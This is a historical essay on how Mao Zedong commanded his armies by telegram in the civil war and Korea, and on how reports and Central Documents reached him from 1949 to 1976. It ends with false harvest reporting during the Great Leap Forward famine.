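From the summer of 1946 Mao's armies fought Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists on several fronts, often hundreds of kilometres apart. Mao directed them mainly by radio telegram, and he directed his army in Korea the same way from October 1950. These telegrams are the nearest Chinese equivalent to Stalin's holiday letters, because a commander in Manchuria couldn't meet Mao in person and had to put his questions and objections in writing.

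### The 408 telegrams

Chinese accounts of the civil war often mention 408 telegrams sent from Xibaipo, a village in Hebei province where Mao had his headquarters from May 1948 to March 1949. The party centre sent them between September 1948 and January 1949, according to the head of a course taught in the village, quoted in Hebei Daily (2026). They directed the three campaigns that decided the war: Liaoshen in Manchuria, Huaihai around the city of Xuzhou, and Pingjin around Beijing and Tianjin. According to Xinhua, the campaigns lasted 142 days in all, which gives an average of 2.9 telegrams a day.

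The figure of 408 covers the whole party centre, where Zhou Enlai, the acting chief of staff, also drafted telegrams. If Mao wrote half of the 408, he averaged about one and a half a day, and he may well have written more. Chen's *How Mao Zedong Summarized the Experience of Revolutionary War* quotes a statement that Mao generally drafted the party's important telegrams himself, but this is a tribute rather than a count. The figure seems to come only from official Chinese sources, and outside historians can't check it against the party's archives.

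The count of 408 telegrams also leaves out much of Mao's work. It covers only the three great campaigns, while an exhibition at Xibaipo lists 24 battles that the leaders directed from the village, according to Shijiazhuang News (2026). The count also excludes everything the commanders sent in, which Mao had to read before he could answer.

Mao's three telegrams a day were fewer than the ten items a day that the Soviet Politburo settled in the 1930s, but each could take longer. Stalin could approve a ministry's draft with a signature, while Mao often had to write the order himself. If each telegram took an hour to think through and write, he would have spent three hours a day on them, not counting any reading.

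Historians have no reliable total of Mao's telegrams to his field commanders for the whole civil war, or for Korea. In 1992 Li Xiaobing, Wang Xi and Chen Jian published English translations of 46 telegrams about sending troops to Korea, all from July to October 1950. A larger collection, Mao (2021), has 478 documents from 1949–1958, mainly letters and telegrams. That is about one a week, so the collection can only be a small part of what he wrote.

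### From draft to reply

Mao usually worked through the night and wrote his drafts by hand, in the name of the Central Committee or its Military Commission. He had few staff. Li and Zhang (2021) report in *Xibaipo* that guides at the site describe the military headquarters as four bungalows with one telephone, two maps and three sets of tables and chairs. The buildings visitors see are copies, put up after a reservoir was built near the original site.

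Morse code has no signs for Chinese characters, so clerks replaced each character with a four-digit number from a code book and then encrypted the numbers. A radio operator sent the digits to another operator, who wrote them down for clerks to decrypt and turn back into characters. A telegram of 500 characters came to 2,000 digits. At 80 digits a minute, sending it would have taken 25 minutes if the signal held, and the coding and decoding could take much longer.

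A commander who received a telegram from Mao had to find out whether the order still made sense, consult his colleagues and reply by telegram. Even an urgent exchange could take most of a day, and the enemy might have moved by then. Commanders were supposed to get approval before a major campaign, but they sometimes went ahead without waiting for it.

Mao preferred to give orders by telegram. In April 1949 he told his armies and provincial committees that senior bodies should rely mainly on telegrams, because they were fast and gave subordinates a written text to follow. Chen's examples show that many of Mao's telegrams taught general lessons instead of ordering a particular move. In June 1946, after troops in Shanxi used explosives to break into a fortified town, Mao told every brigade and regiment to organise demolition units. That August he told commanders to use four times the enemy's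 numbers, or at least three, when attacking regular troops.

A rule like this spared Mao many separate decisions. A commander who could muster only twice the enemy's numbers didn't have to ask him whether to attack. Stalin's officials had few such rules.

### The reporting system of 1948

Mao's bigger difficulty was learning what his commanders were doing. On 7 January 1948 he issued a directive, "On Setting Up a System of Reports" (Mao 1961, *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). It required the secretary of each regional party bureau to send him a general report every two months, in the first ten days of the month. The secretary, not his assistants, had to write it. The report was to cover the war, land reform, the economy, propaganda and the party itself in about 1,000 characters, and normally no more than 2,000.

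The leaders of the field armies and military areas had to send a similar report every two months, on matters such as discipline, morale and tactics. They already reported monthly on casualties and ammunition.

The length limit made the general reports quick to read. If a dozen bureaus and armies had each sent the full 2,000 characters, Mao would have received 24,000 characters every two months, which he could have read in 80 minutes at 300 characters a minute. The ban on assistants also removed one chance for staff to soften the news, though a bureau secretary could still soften it himself.

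The directive did less to limit the total amount of paperwork. The routine reports came on top of ordinary telegrams about operations, and a supplement in March required the bureaus to send Mao copies of the policy instructions they issued to lower levels. In August he issued detailed rules on what commanders had to ask about before acting and what they had to report afterwards. Mao wanted shorter reports on more subjects, and after 1949 he made similar demands of the civilian government.

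The party's Northeast Bureau, headed by Lin Biao, who also commanded the armies in Manchuria, still hadn't sent the required reports by the summer of 1948. Mao rebuked it in August, and it replied with a self-criticism. Chen records that Mao circulated the self-criticism together with the centre's answer, so every other bureau could see the consequences of not reporting.

### Lin Biao and Jinzhou

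By the spring of 1948 the Nationalists held little in Manchuria except Changchun in the north, Shenyang in the middle and a strip around Jinzhou in the south-west, on the railway to the rest of China. Mao wanted to capture Jinzhou to trap their armies in Manchuria. Lin preferred to take Changchun first because it was closer to his bases, while an army at Jinzhou would depend on a long supply line with enemy troops on both sides.

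In April Lin proposed to attack Changchun, and Mao agreed, although he thought Lin exaggerated the difficulties of going south. A first attack in May went badly. Lin then besieged the city, and by most estimates more than 100,000 civilians starved. In July Lin accepted that the main army should go south, but he put off the move through August, citing supplies among other reasons. On 7 September Mao telegraphed him to concentrate on the Jinzhou front and leave the garrisons of Changchun and Shenyang alone. This telegram opens *The Concept of Operations for the Liaohsi-Shenyang Campaign* (Mao, 1948).

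The campaign began on 12 September. On 2 October Lin was on his way to the front by train when he learned that Nationalist reinforcements were arriving at Huludao, a port near Jinzhou. Over the next two days, his telegrams and Mao's crossed.

| Time sent | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 10 p.m. | Lin | Raises the possibility of turning back to attack Changchun |
| 3 October, 9 a.m. | Lin | Will attack Jinzhou after all |
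| 3 October, 5 p.m. | Mao | Rebukes Lin and tells him to keep to the plan |
| 3 October, 7 p.m. | Mao | Repeats the order and gives further reasons |
| 4 October | Mao | Welcomes the decision to attack Jinzhou |

Mao sent his first answer nineteen hours after Lin's question. By then Lin had changed his mind, because his political commissar, Luo Ronghuan, had argued with him on the train. At 7 p.m. Mao was still replying to a proposal Lin had dropped ten hours earlier. Mao's rebukes came too late to affect the decision, though his insistence on Jinzhou over the previous months had given Luo a strong argument.

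Later accounts of Lin's hesitation call for some caution. He died in 1971 while fleeing China after an alleged plot against Mao, and from then on nobody in the party had a reason to defend him. The times on the telegrams are better evidence than the memoirs, and they show that he did waver, but for less than a day.

On 10 October Mao asked Lin to report the enemy's movements and his own progress and losses every two or three days during the assault, which Mao expected to be a very tense period. A leader who gets reports that infrequently can't direct the fighting. Stalin, by contrast, expected daily reports.

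Jinzhou fell on 15 October. Mao then wanted Lin to attack the Nationalists around Huludao, but Lin proposed turning back to destroy an army that had come out of Shenyang, and Mao agreed. Destroying that army largely decided the campaign. The party editors of Mao's telegrams write that his plan "was fully carried out", but they omit Lin's part in changing it.

### Su Yu and the Yangtze

Su Yu served under Chen Yi, the commander of the East China Field Army. On 27 January 1948 Mao telegraphed Su a plan to send him across the Yangtze with three columns, each roughly the size of an army corps. Mao expected the Nationalists to pull twenty or thirty brigades out of central China to chase Su. The same idea had worked the year before, when another Communist army marched into the Dabie Mountains, north of the river, and drew enemy troops after it.

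Su had doubts and told Mao about them within days, but he also began preparing his troops for the crossing. On 18 April he sent a longer telegram arguing against the plan. His force of about 100,000 would have to march a great distance without a base or heavy weapons, and he expected to lose about half of it. He also doubted that Chiang would send his best troops south, where the terrain didn't suit their equipment. Su thought the same three columns could destroy more of the enemy by staying to fight large battles in central China.

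Mao called Su and Chen Yi to a leadership meeting, held from 30 April to 7 May at Chengnanzhuang, a village in Hebei. Su explained his case in person, and the leaders accepted it. They postponed the crossing for four to eight months, during which Su was to destroy between five and twelve enemy brigades. In June and July he briefly captured the city of Kaifeng and inflicted heavy losses on the Nationalists in eastern Henan.

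Mao had known of Su's objections for three months before he changed his mind. The meeting probably made a difference, because Mao could question Su about marches and supplies and get immediate answers. Su gained from objecting, as Mao put him in effective command of the East China Field Army. Other commanders could see that a reasoned objection need not ruin a career, a conclusion few Soviet ministers could have drawn from Voznesensky's fate.

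In September Su proposed another campaign, between the Huai River and the sea, and Mao approved it the next day. Mao's instructions of 11 October, *The Concept of Operations for the Huai-Hai Campaign* (Mao, 1948), begin with "a few points for your consideration". He then names the army to destroy first, under Huang Baitao, and lists towns and railway stations to capture. The polite opening left room for objections, but the telegram was much more detailed than a general directive.

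On 8 November Su and his deputy chief of staff suggested expanding the plan to trap the main Nationalist force around Xuzhou before it could retreat south, and Mao agreed the next day. A week later he set up a committee of five commanders to run the campaign. On 24 November he told its three leading members, Liu Bocheng, Chen Yi and Deng Xiaoping, to decide urgent matters without asking for instructions.

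On 30 December 1948, Mao cabled Stalin that the successes near Xuzhou were "considerably greater than we expected". He reported that his forces had finished off 35 enemy divisions and surrounded 19 more (Mao 1948, *Cable, Mao Zedong to Stalin*). Mao's editors put the final Nationalist losses at over 555,000 troops.

### Korea

In October 1950 Mao sent an army under Peng Dehuai into Korea to fight the mainly American forces of the United Nations. Some of his first orders were very specific. On 18 October he told the troops to begin crossing the Yalu River the following evening, to cross only between dusk and four in the morning, and to be under cover by five. He was less exact about numbers, ordering two or three divisions to cross on the first night and letting the commanders send more or fewer on the second, depending on how the first night went.

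Mao abandoned the plan behind these orders in less than a week. On 14 October he expected the army to have time to build defensive lines in the mountains north of Pyongyang, and perhaps to wait six months before attacking. The UN forces took Pyongyang on the 19th, the day the crossing began, and pushed on quickly towards the Chinese border. In the early hours of the 21st Mao telegraphed Peng to get ready for battle within days rather than prepare a defence first. Peng had gone ahead into Korea with a small party, and for a time his headquarters staff had trouble reaching him. The first battle began on 25 October.

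In his telegram of 5 November, Mao gave Peng direct command of the newly arrived Ninth Army Group and said that Beijing would not control it from a distance. But in the same telegram he limited Peng's discretion by ordering one of the group's armies to go straight to the town of Kanggye and on to Changjin, near the Chosin Reservoir.

Mao chose the right place to send the Ninth Army Group, but his order to get there within a few days left too little time to equip it for the cold. The soldiers had come from eastern China, and many went into the Korean mountains without proper winter clothing. They drove the Americans out of the reservoir area in December, but frostbite disabled nearly 30,000 of them.

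After these victories Peng wanted to stop north of the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South Korea, and rest his army until spring. On 13 December Mao told him to cross it, because a halt would look like weakness abroad. Peng obeyed but warned against expecting a quick victory, and Mao agreed that Peng should advance cautiously and stop when he needed to. The Chinese took Seoul on 4 January 1951. Peng halted a few days later, although the Soviet ambassador and the North Koreans wanted him to continue.

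Supply now limited Peng more than any instruction in Mao's telegrams. His soldiers carried food for about a week, and American aircraft attacked the roads and railways behind them, so an offensive weakened after seven or eight days however good the plan. When the UN forces attacked in late January, Peng proposed a limited withdrawal. Mao replied on 28 January by ordering a new offensive to reach roughly the 36th parallel. Peng's army was too tired and hungry to get near it. He won one battle in February, failed in another and began to retreat.

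Peng then went to see Mao, as Su Yu had done in 1948. He reached Beijing on 21 February and described the condition of the troops. In his memoirs, Peng recalls that Mao told him to win quickly if he could and slowly if he could not. He wrote them for interrogators during the Cultural Revolution, years after Mao had dismissed him, so he had reason to show that Mao had approved his conduct of the war. But the instruction fits what followed, as the Chinese gave up Seoul in March without a major battle for the city.

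One more large offensive, in April and May, ended in heavy losses. On 26 May Mao advised Peng to stop trying to surround whole American divisions and to have each Chinese army aim to destroy one battalion at a time. This was another general rule, like his 1946 rule on numbers, and it suited a front that hardly moved after armistice talks began in July. Peng returned to Beijing in April 1952, and his deputies commanded in Korea until the armistice of July 1953.

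### Detailed control or general direction

Some of the telegrams suggest that Mao controlled operations in detail. In October 1947, according to a title in *Mao's Road to Power*, an English edition of his writings, he ordered the forces of Chen Yi and Su Yu to fight small battles and not large ones for the next month or two. Other telegrams are closer to advice, and commanders often answered with a different plan.

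On the whole, Mao made the largest decisions himself, such as whether to fight at Jinzhou, cross the Yangtze or cross the 38th parallel. On smaller matters, his detailed instructions were often proposals, which he dropped when a commander gave him a good reason. Su and Peng each had to see him in person to change a major decision, but he accepted smaller changes by telegram within a day or so. Chen, who admires Mao's command, concedes that the centre could hardly guide every detail.

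Temperament only partly explains why Mao left decisions to his field commanders. He had few staff and slow communications, and the commanders knew the ground better than he did. He could also judge them by clear results, such as whether a city had fallen. He interfered most during the army's first months in Korea, when the political stakes were highest and he had just moved it into unfamiliar country.

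The choice of documents may distort this picture, probably in Mao's favour. Party editors selected most of the published telegrams. They acknowledge in the *Selected Works* that the collection is incomplete, partly because many letters and telegrams were lost in the wars, and that Mao read the articles and revised a few. Their notes also make his plans look more successful than they were. On 11 December 1948 he proposed attacking the port of Tanggu before Tianjin in the Pingjin campaign. His commanders found that Tanggu was hard to surround because it lay open to the sea, and on 29 December Mao agreed that they should take Tianjin first. Yet the note to his 11 December telegram, *The Concept of Operations for the Peiping-Tientsin Campaign* (Mao 1948), says that his concept was "fully realized".

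The commanders' side appeared in print much later. The edition of Su Yu's military papers was completed in 1987, three years after his death. Its editors found more than a thousand of his wartime papers and printed about 150, most of them for the first time. The introduction praises Su for faithfully and creatively carrying out Mao's strategic intentions.

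## Mao and the flow of government papers, 1949–1976

During the civil war Mao heard mostly from a few commanders. After October 1949 ministries and provinces wrote to him as well, often to report rather than to ask for anything. The General Office, which handled the party centre's paperwork, passed him documents through his secretaries. Some secretaries, including Chen Boda, Hu Qiaomu and Tian Jiaying, also drafted texts for him. Mao circled his name on a paper to show he had read it. If he wanted something done, he wrote an instruction in the margin, and officials copied it to the people he named.

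One note from Mao could occupy many senior people. On 16 October 1954 he wrote a letter about a scholarly dispute over the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Tanaka's *現代中国政治の転換と華国鋒*, a Japanese study of how the party edited Mao's works, reproduces the list of 28 readers Mao wrote on the envelope, including Zhou Enlai and Peng Dehuai, by then the defence minister. Mao's comments in the spring of 1964, listed in *Volume 11 of Mao Zedong's Manuscript since the founding*, dealt with subjects as different as the Foreign Ministry's political study classes and a conference of poorer peasants in Hunan.

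Tanaka counts 2,455 items for 1949–1957 in the original thirteen-volume edition of Mao's manuscripts. They average nearly six a week and include poems and talks as well as working papers. The edition has 466 items for 1950 and 470 for 1952, but only 183 for 1953 and 174 for 1957. The end of the Korean War probably explains part of the fall, since Mao no longer had to send telegrams to an army in the field. The count can't show whether he also wrote less on other subjects or the editors printed less of what he wrote.

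Gong Yuzhi, a senior figure in the office that produced the edition, said it was meant to include practically all of Mao's manuscripts, even those the party now thought mistaken. It evidently fell well short, since Xinhua's *《建国以来毛泽东文稿》(1-20册)、《毛泽东年谱》(1-9卷)出版发行* (2023) announced a revised edition with 1,069 additional items. The agency's English report, *Revised books on Mao's articles and life chronicles published* (2023), gives 1,069 as the total for the whole edition, which can't be right, because the old edition had more than twice that many for the years up to 1957 alone.

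If Mao wrote twice as many items as the old edition printed for those years, he wrote roughly one to two a day. He may have read far more papers without writing on them.

### The rule of May 1953

On 10 March 1953 the CPC Central Committee (1953) decided that all major government policies and plans needed its approval. It wanted to keep the government from drifting away from the party's leadership. The decision sent more business to the party centre, and Mao then took control of what the centre issued.

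On 19 May Mao ruled that documents and telegrams in the Central Committee's name were invalid unless he had gone over them before they were sent. He also ordered a check of everything sent since the previous August to find any papers he had not seen, except those sent while he was travelling or ill. He complained that officials had several times issued resolutions from Central Committee meetings without showing them to him.

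The party published these notes in 1977 as *Liu Shao-chi and Yang Shang-kun Criticized for Breach of Discipline* (Mao 1953). Liu Shaoqi was Mao's deputy in the party, and Yang Shangkun ran the General Office. By 1977 Liu had been dead for eight years and was still officially a traitor. Tanaka reports that later editors gave the notes a neutral title and said the old one had served the political needs of its time. The rule was real, but the title is poor evidence that Mao was already trying to bring Liu down in 1953.

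### Central Documents

The rule covered the *Central Documents*, the numbered series in which the party leadership sent instructions and information to lower levels. They officially came from the Central Committee, but the Politburo, its Standing Committee or Mao alone approved nearly all of them, according to Lieberthal's *Central Documents and Politburo Politics in China* (1978). Lieberthal worked from texts that had reached the West, not all of which he could authenticate. He also interviewed former officials, but none had helped draft a Central Document.

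A ministry often needed a Central Document because it could not write to a province's party committee itself. The Ministry of Education, for example, could write to a province's education department, but the party committee could take formal written orders from Beijing only as Central Documents. Local party secretaries had to arrange labour and transport for the summer harvest, so a directive on it might go out as a Central Document even if the Politburo had barely discussed it.

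Officials could tell from a document's title how strictly to follow it. They had to carry out an "order" to the letter. An "instruction" bound them only to its spirit, so they worked out a local plan and sent it up for approval. An "opinion" invited them to discuss the question and try things out. Lieberthal found that most Central Documents allowed some flexibility, and that perhaps a majority weren't decisions but reference material or examples to praise or criticise. This flexibility meant the centre didn't have to foresee conditions in every county, but local officials had to judge what the spirit of a document was.

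A remark from Mao could start the drafting of a document. The Politburo member responsible for the field then had his staff collect information and write a draft, and discussed it with them at a "report meeting". The drafting of a programme for the Academy of Sciences in 1975 shows the pace. Hu Yaobang arrived at the Academy with a new leadership team on 18 July, and they spent twenty of their first thirty days on the draft. On 1 August Hu went through it with Deng Xiaoping, who was then running the government. Other officials objected to some points, Hu revised them, and one of Deng's advisers commented on the result. On 17 August Hu sent Deng another version, with a letter pointing out his changes.

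Major documents often went through three or more drafts. The party archives kept every version and the comments on it, so an official's advice could be held against him years later. Careful drafters looked up what Mao had already said on the subject, so he could influence a long text without reading it until the end of the drafting.

Outsiders know the numbering only from 1967 onward. The series had reached 396 by 22 December of that year, or about 34 documents a month. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against much of his own party, had broken most other links between Beijing and the provinces. Output then fell to about seven a month in 1969–1971 and three or four in 1972–1974. Mao could easily have read that many. The 1953 rule also covered telegrams, so it may have taken much more of his time in its early years.

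The State Council issued its own series of documents, which did not need Mao's approval and were usually much longer and more technical than Central Documents. Lieberthal points out that Mao's approval made Central Documents more attractive to other leaders. A Politburo member who got his view into one could present it as Mao's own.

### Nanning and the sixty points

In January 1958 Mao told a conference in the southern city of Nanning that he had not read the economic officials' documents for two years and did not expect to read them that year either. He said the officials produced a document for approval ten minutes before a meeting, and that the Politburo had become "a voting machine". These remarks come from *Talks At The Nanning Conference* (Mao 1958), which Red Guards, the student groups of the Cultural Revolution, later printed without the party's permission.

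Like Stalin, Mao complained that his colleagues wanted a rubber stamp, but he explained the problem more precisely. The figures in a finished economic plan depend on one another. If Mao wanted more steel, the planners would have to take more coal and railway wagons from something else. A leader who sees the plan just before a vote can't work out these changes, so he has to accept or reject the whole plan. Mao wanted to see the planners' ideas while they were still half-formed, and to get information steadily instead of all at once.

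Refusing to read the papers was an odd way to get earlier and more readable plans, because it told the planners that Mao was displeased but not what they should change. He also disagreed with them over policy. In 1956 they had tried to slow the economy after the rapid growth he had encouraged, and when an editorial that June attacked excessive haste, he wrote on it that he would not read it. He had been willing to deal with economic detail early that year, when he held discussions with 34 ministers. His objection to late and unreadable plans was reasonable, but he probably wouldn't have pressed it so hard if the plans had called for faster growth.

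He set out his remedies at the end of the month in *Sixty Points On Working Methods* (Mao 1958). Officials were to share raw material several times a year and keep rubber-stamping to a minimum. Leaders were to write important documents themselves, or at least help write them, and rely less on secretaries. Members of the central and provincial committees, except the old and sick, were to spend four months a year away from their offices.

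The sixty points also include a rhyme about dividing up power. Party committees were to keep the important powers and spread out the lesser ones. They would make decisions, others would carry them out, and the committees would inspect the results. Mao wrote that he had coined the rhyme in 1953 because he thought power was too dispersed, though people often date it to 1958. He admitted that the old saying behind it normally meant personal dictatorship, but said he meant collective control by party committees.

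The formula doesn't define which powers are important, so somebody has to decide, and a leader who can change his mind about it can take back any question. At Nanning, Mao said that the Central Committee's major powers covered only revolution and agriculture, and that the State Council had the rest. Yet the sixty points assigned party committees fourteen fields of work, with fourteen further headings for industry and fourteen for agriculture. One point commended a district where every household grew a pint of walnuts. A factory manager reading this could not safely assume that any part of his work counted as minor.

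After Nanning, the planners had little standing to resist party secretaries who promised more than the economy could produce, or to question the harvest claims the provinces sent up later in 1958.

### The first and second lines

In the last of the sixty points, Mao said he wanted to give up the chairmanship of the People's Republic, the post of head of state, to save time for his work as party chairman. Liu succeeded him as head of state in April 1959.

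This fitted an arrangement Mao had proposed earlier, which divided the Standing Committee into two "lines". Liu, Zhou, Deng and others in the first line ran daily business, while Mao, in the second, kept to the larger questions. He gave two reasons for this in *Talk At The Report Meeting* (Mao 1966), another Red Guard text. His health was not very good, and he wanted his successors to build up their prestige while he was alive. He drew the second reason from what happened after Stalin's death, when Malenkov lacked the standing to succeed him because he had never held real power while Stalin lived.

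By October 1966 Mao regretted giving up power. He said he had done so deliberately, but that his colleagues had set up "independent kingdoms" and treated him like a dead ancestor. He complained that Deng had not consulted him about anything since 1959. In another version of his remarks that day, *Talk At The General Report Conference Of The Centre's Political Work* (Mao 1966), he complained that Deng had not given him a general report on his work since 1959, which is a much smaller charge and easier to believe.

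Some of Mao's other complaints had nothing to do with the two lines, including one about cooperatives in Shanxi province, which he and Liu had disagreed about in 1951. Mao had not stayed quietly in the second line either. The title of a comment dated 10 August 1962, listed in *毛泽东文革前文字*, a collection of his writings, calls for more reports and requests for instructions from leading bodies.

The rule of 1953 also seems to have remained in force. In February 1966 Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing, wanted to keep a political attack on one of his deputies, the historian Wu Han, within the limits of an academic debate. A Politburo meeting under Liu approved his paper while Mao was in central China, but Peng and some of the other drafters still travelled to Wuhan on 7–8 February to get Mao's consent before they issued it. Red Guards later alleged that Peng had given Mao a misleading summary and then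 invented his approval. Lieberthal concludes more cautiously that even Peng, who had strong reasons to avoid Mao, had to go to him. If the Red Guards were right, the rule had a serious weakness, because Mao could be asked to approve a summary that did not match the text.

Mao had the paper withdrawn in May and removed Peng. He could evidently still overturn a decision whenever he chose, but it was harder for him to start something through unwilling officials. In *Talk At The Central Work Conference* (Mao 1966), he said that the public attack on Wu Han had begun in Shanghai because nobody in Beijing would do it. He was explaining a purge to the officials who had survived it, so he had reason to exaggerate his helplessness. Still, the first article against Wu Han did appear in Shanghai, in November 1965.

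### The work teams of 1966

On 1 June 1966 Mao ordered the national radio to broadcast a poster in which Nie Yuanzi, a lecturer at Peking University, and some colleagues attacked the university's leaders. Students across the country began to denounce their teachers and officials. Mao was away from Beijing, and he had not said how far the students could go or who should control them.

Liu and Deng sent work teams of officials into the schools and universities, as the party usually did in a campaign. By most accounts they visited Mao in Hangzhou that June, and he left them to handle it as they saw fit. Some of the teams protected the existing leaders, restricted the students and labelled their critics counter-revolutionaries.

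Mao returned to Beijing in mid-July. On the 21st, in *Talk to the Leaders of the Centre* (Mao 1966), he said that he was sorry to find things so quiet, and that only warlords had suppressed student movements in the past. The next day he told regional party secretaries that the work teams knew nothing and got in the way, and that he wanted teachers and students to form their own groups to lead the movement (*Speech At A Meeting With Regional Secretaries*, Mao 1966).

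He still had not decided what to do with the teams. In the same speech he asked whether they could become liaison teams, worried that advisory teams might have too much power, and suggested calling them observers. The Beijing party committee withdrew its teams within about a week. On 29 July Liu told a large meeting of students that he did not know how to carry out a cultural revolution.

For seven weeks, officials had to guess what Mao wanted. They had good reason to think he wanted a campaign under party control, as in the past. Those who acted on this guess became targets, and their successors had even less to guide them. In October, Mao repeated a complaint from officials that they understood the principles but didn't know how to handle concrete problems. He said that at first he couldn't see why. In Henan, seven or eight of the province's ten party secretaries were busy receiving visitors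 and had no answers ready when angry students arrived.

Some historians think Mao set a trap for Liu and Deng. He said he had not foreseen that the broadcast would throw the whole country into turmoil, which suggests he was improvising. But he was trying to reassure frightened officials when he said this, so it doesn't settle the question. Whether or not he planned it, his silence in June let him blame Liu and Deng in July for a method he had not forbidden.

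Mao's withdrawal from daily business preserved his power over the other leaders. He could let them act, see how things turned out and then condemn what they had done. By the end of 1966 Liu and Deng had lost their influence. But Mao had less control over what happened in schools and provinces, because nobody there could turn a slogan into a definite instruction without risking condemnation too. In 1967 he had to send in the army to restore order.

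### Access to Mao in the 1970s

Zhou Enlai ran much of the government's daily business, and after Lin Biao's death in 1971 he managed the Politburo's as well. In July 1973 Mao complained that the Foreign Ministry, which Zhou supervised, did not discuss big matters and sent him small ones every day. The situation he described is very close to the dictator's curse. Mao kept foreign policy for himself, and a minister who misjudged what he would think important had a lot to lose.

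Mao fell gravely ill early in 1972. By 1974 he was nearly blind with cataracts, and a nerve disease had made his speech hard to understand. An operation in the summer of 1975 restored some sight in one eye. Zhang Yufeng, a former attendant on his special train, became his confidential secretary. She read documents to him and told visitors what he was saying. Two women from the Foreign Ministry, Wang Hairong and Tang Wensheng, carried messages between him and other leaders until his nephew Mao Yuanxin took over as his link with the Politburo in the autumn of 1975.

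These people could affect what Mao heard and how others understood him, but none of them fully controlled him. Even his wife, Jiang Qing, often needed permission to see him. In early 1975 her ally Yao Wenyuan wanted a campaign against "empiricism", by which he meant officials who put practical work ahead of theory. He had the phrase added to a Xinhua news agency draft and sent it to Mao for approval as a Central Document. On 23 April Mao changed the target to "revisionism", which he noted included both empiricism and dogmatism. Lieberthal relies here on an account Xinhua published after Yao's fall, when it had good reason to make him look like a schemer. If the account is accurate, Mao could still spoil a colleague's plan by changing a few words.

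Deng had returned to office in 1973, and he took over most of the government's work as Zhou's cancer grew worse. He tried to protect himself by quoting Mao. He declared that three of Mao's instructions, on studying theory, on stability and unity, and on developing the economy, were together the "key link" in all work, but Mao had never said that the three were equally important.

In early November 1975 Mao Yuanxin told his uncle that Deng rarely spoke of the Cultural Revolution's achievements. It is unclear how much this changed Mao's mind, since he had chosen his nephew for the job and may already have doubted Deng. Tanaka reports that on 10 November Deng told Hu Qiaomu that his formula had been wrong, because Mao had said that class struggle alone was the key link. Three programmes that Deng's staff had drafted that year, including the one for the Academy of Sciences, were not adopted.

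Zhou died on 8 January 1976, and the first Central Document of the year did not go out until 3 February. After that, an average of fewer than two a month went out, even counting several that announced the arrest of Jiang Qing and her allies in October, after Mao's death. Lieberthal thinks Mao's frailty and the struggle among the other leaders had partly paralysed the party centre. Mao's power over appointments lasted longer. In April, after crowds in Tiananmen Square had mourned Zhou and denounced Jiang's group, Mao Yuanxin brought Mao reports of the protests. On 7 April Mao, who could barely speak, had the Politburo remove Deng from all his posts and make Hua Guofeng premier.

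## False reports and the famine of the Great Leap Forward

The most destructive false reports of Mao's rule were about grain. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and multiply its harvests, partly by merging villages into large *people's communes*. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–1961 range from about sixteen million to well over thirty million. The leaders relied on the reported harvest to decide how much grain to take from the villages, how much to export, how much land to sow and how many peasants to move into industry. A single false figure could therefore lead to several bad decisions, however much time Mao had for them.

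### Rising targets and record yields

The exaggeration started with the plans. Mao's sixty points of January 1958 gave the party centre two production plans, one that it had to fulfil and a higher one that it hoped to fulfil. The higher plan became the minimum for the provinces, which added higher plans of their own. If counties did the same and every level added 10 per cent, a central target of 100 would become 110 for a province, 121 for a county and 133 for a commune. The planners might have objected if Mao had not just attacked them at Nanning.

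Officials then competed to report record yields, which newspapers called "satellites" after the Soviet ones of 1957. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the competition to 8 June 1958, when village officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the claimed wheat record was 64 tonnes. Guangdong claimed a rice yield of 453 tonnes per hectare on 5 September, compared with about ten for a very good crop today.

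*Misjudgment and Persistence* (Wang 2022), a study of Mao's part in the famine, reports that a county in Guangxi claimed a yield of more than 970 tonnes per hectare a few days later, after crowding the plants from about sixty fields into one. To reach that total, the original fields would have needed to yield 16 tonnes per hectare. A cooperative that Mao visited in Shandong had been getting about two, so somebody in Guangxi must have faked the weighing as well.

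The leaders encouraged the race to promise higher yields. In August the head of the Shandong cooperative told Mao that he had raised his target from 150 tonnes per hectare to 300, and Mao praised him for doing things on a grand scale. When a commune in Jiangsu promised Liu Shaoqi 75 tonnes, he asked whether it could manage more. Qian Xuesen, the country's leading rocket scientist, had already argued in print that the available energy would allow about 60 tonnes of starch per hectare a year. A county official who doubted such figures would have been contradicting Mao, Liu and Qian.

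He would also have remembered the Anti-rightist Campaign of 1957–58, in which the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticising its policies on farming and grain. Mao's allies removed the cautious party leader of Henan, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, rose to the Politburo. If a neighbouring county claimed to have tripled its harvest, an honest report made an official look lazy or disloyal.

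Beijing had few other ways to learn the truth. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a food shortage. Local statistical offices answered to local party leaders. According to Fan and colleagues, Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. At least some provinces may therefore have had real figures that nobody in Beijing saw.

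### The harvest of 1958

On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, reported to Mao that the year's harvest would be 425 million tons, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The party announced 375 million in December. The later official estimate is 200 million.

Tan's estimate supposedly allowed for exaggeration, but the claims of the 22 provinces listed by Fan and colleagues alone add up to 417 million tons, so he can't have reduced them by much. A larger discount would have improved the total but not the figures for each province, because some officials had lied more than others. Shandong's officials reported four times the real harvest, while Jilin's overstated theirs by only 13 per cent. Dividing every claim by 2.25 would have given the correct total for the 22 provinces, but it would have credited Shandong with 80 per cent more grain than it had and Jilin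 with only half.

The state set its compulsory grain purchases according to the expected harvest. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that the state demanded 80 to 90 per cent of each area's surplus. Suppose a county harvests 100 tons and needs 80 for food, seed and animals. At 85 per cent of the surplus, the state takes 17 tons and leaves 83. If the county's officials report 140 tons, the surplus on paper is 60 tons, so the state takes 51 and leaves 49. Overstating the harvest by 40 per cent has tripled the amount taken and left the county 31 tons short of what it needs.

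The national figures followed the same pattern. The table gives them in millions of tons, using official statistics published after Mao's death. The claimed harvest for 1959 is calculated from He and Wu's figure of 59 per cent for that year's exaggeration.

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed harvest | – | 375 | 270 | – |
| Later official estimate | 195 | 200 | 170 | 144 |
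| Grain taken by the state | 48 | 59 | 67 | 51 |
| Share of claimed harvest taken | – | 16% | 25% | – |
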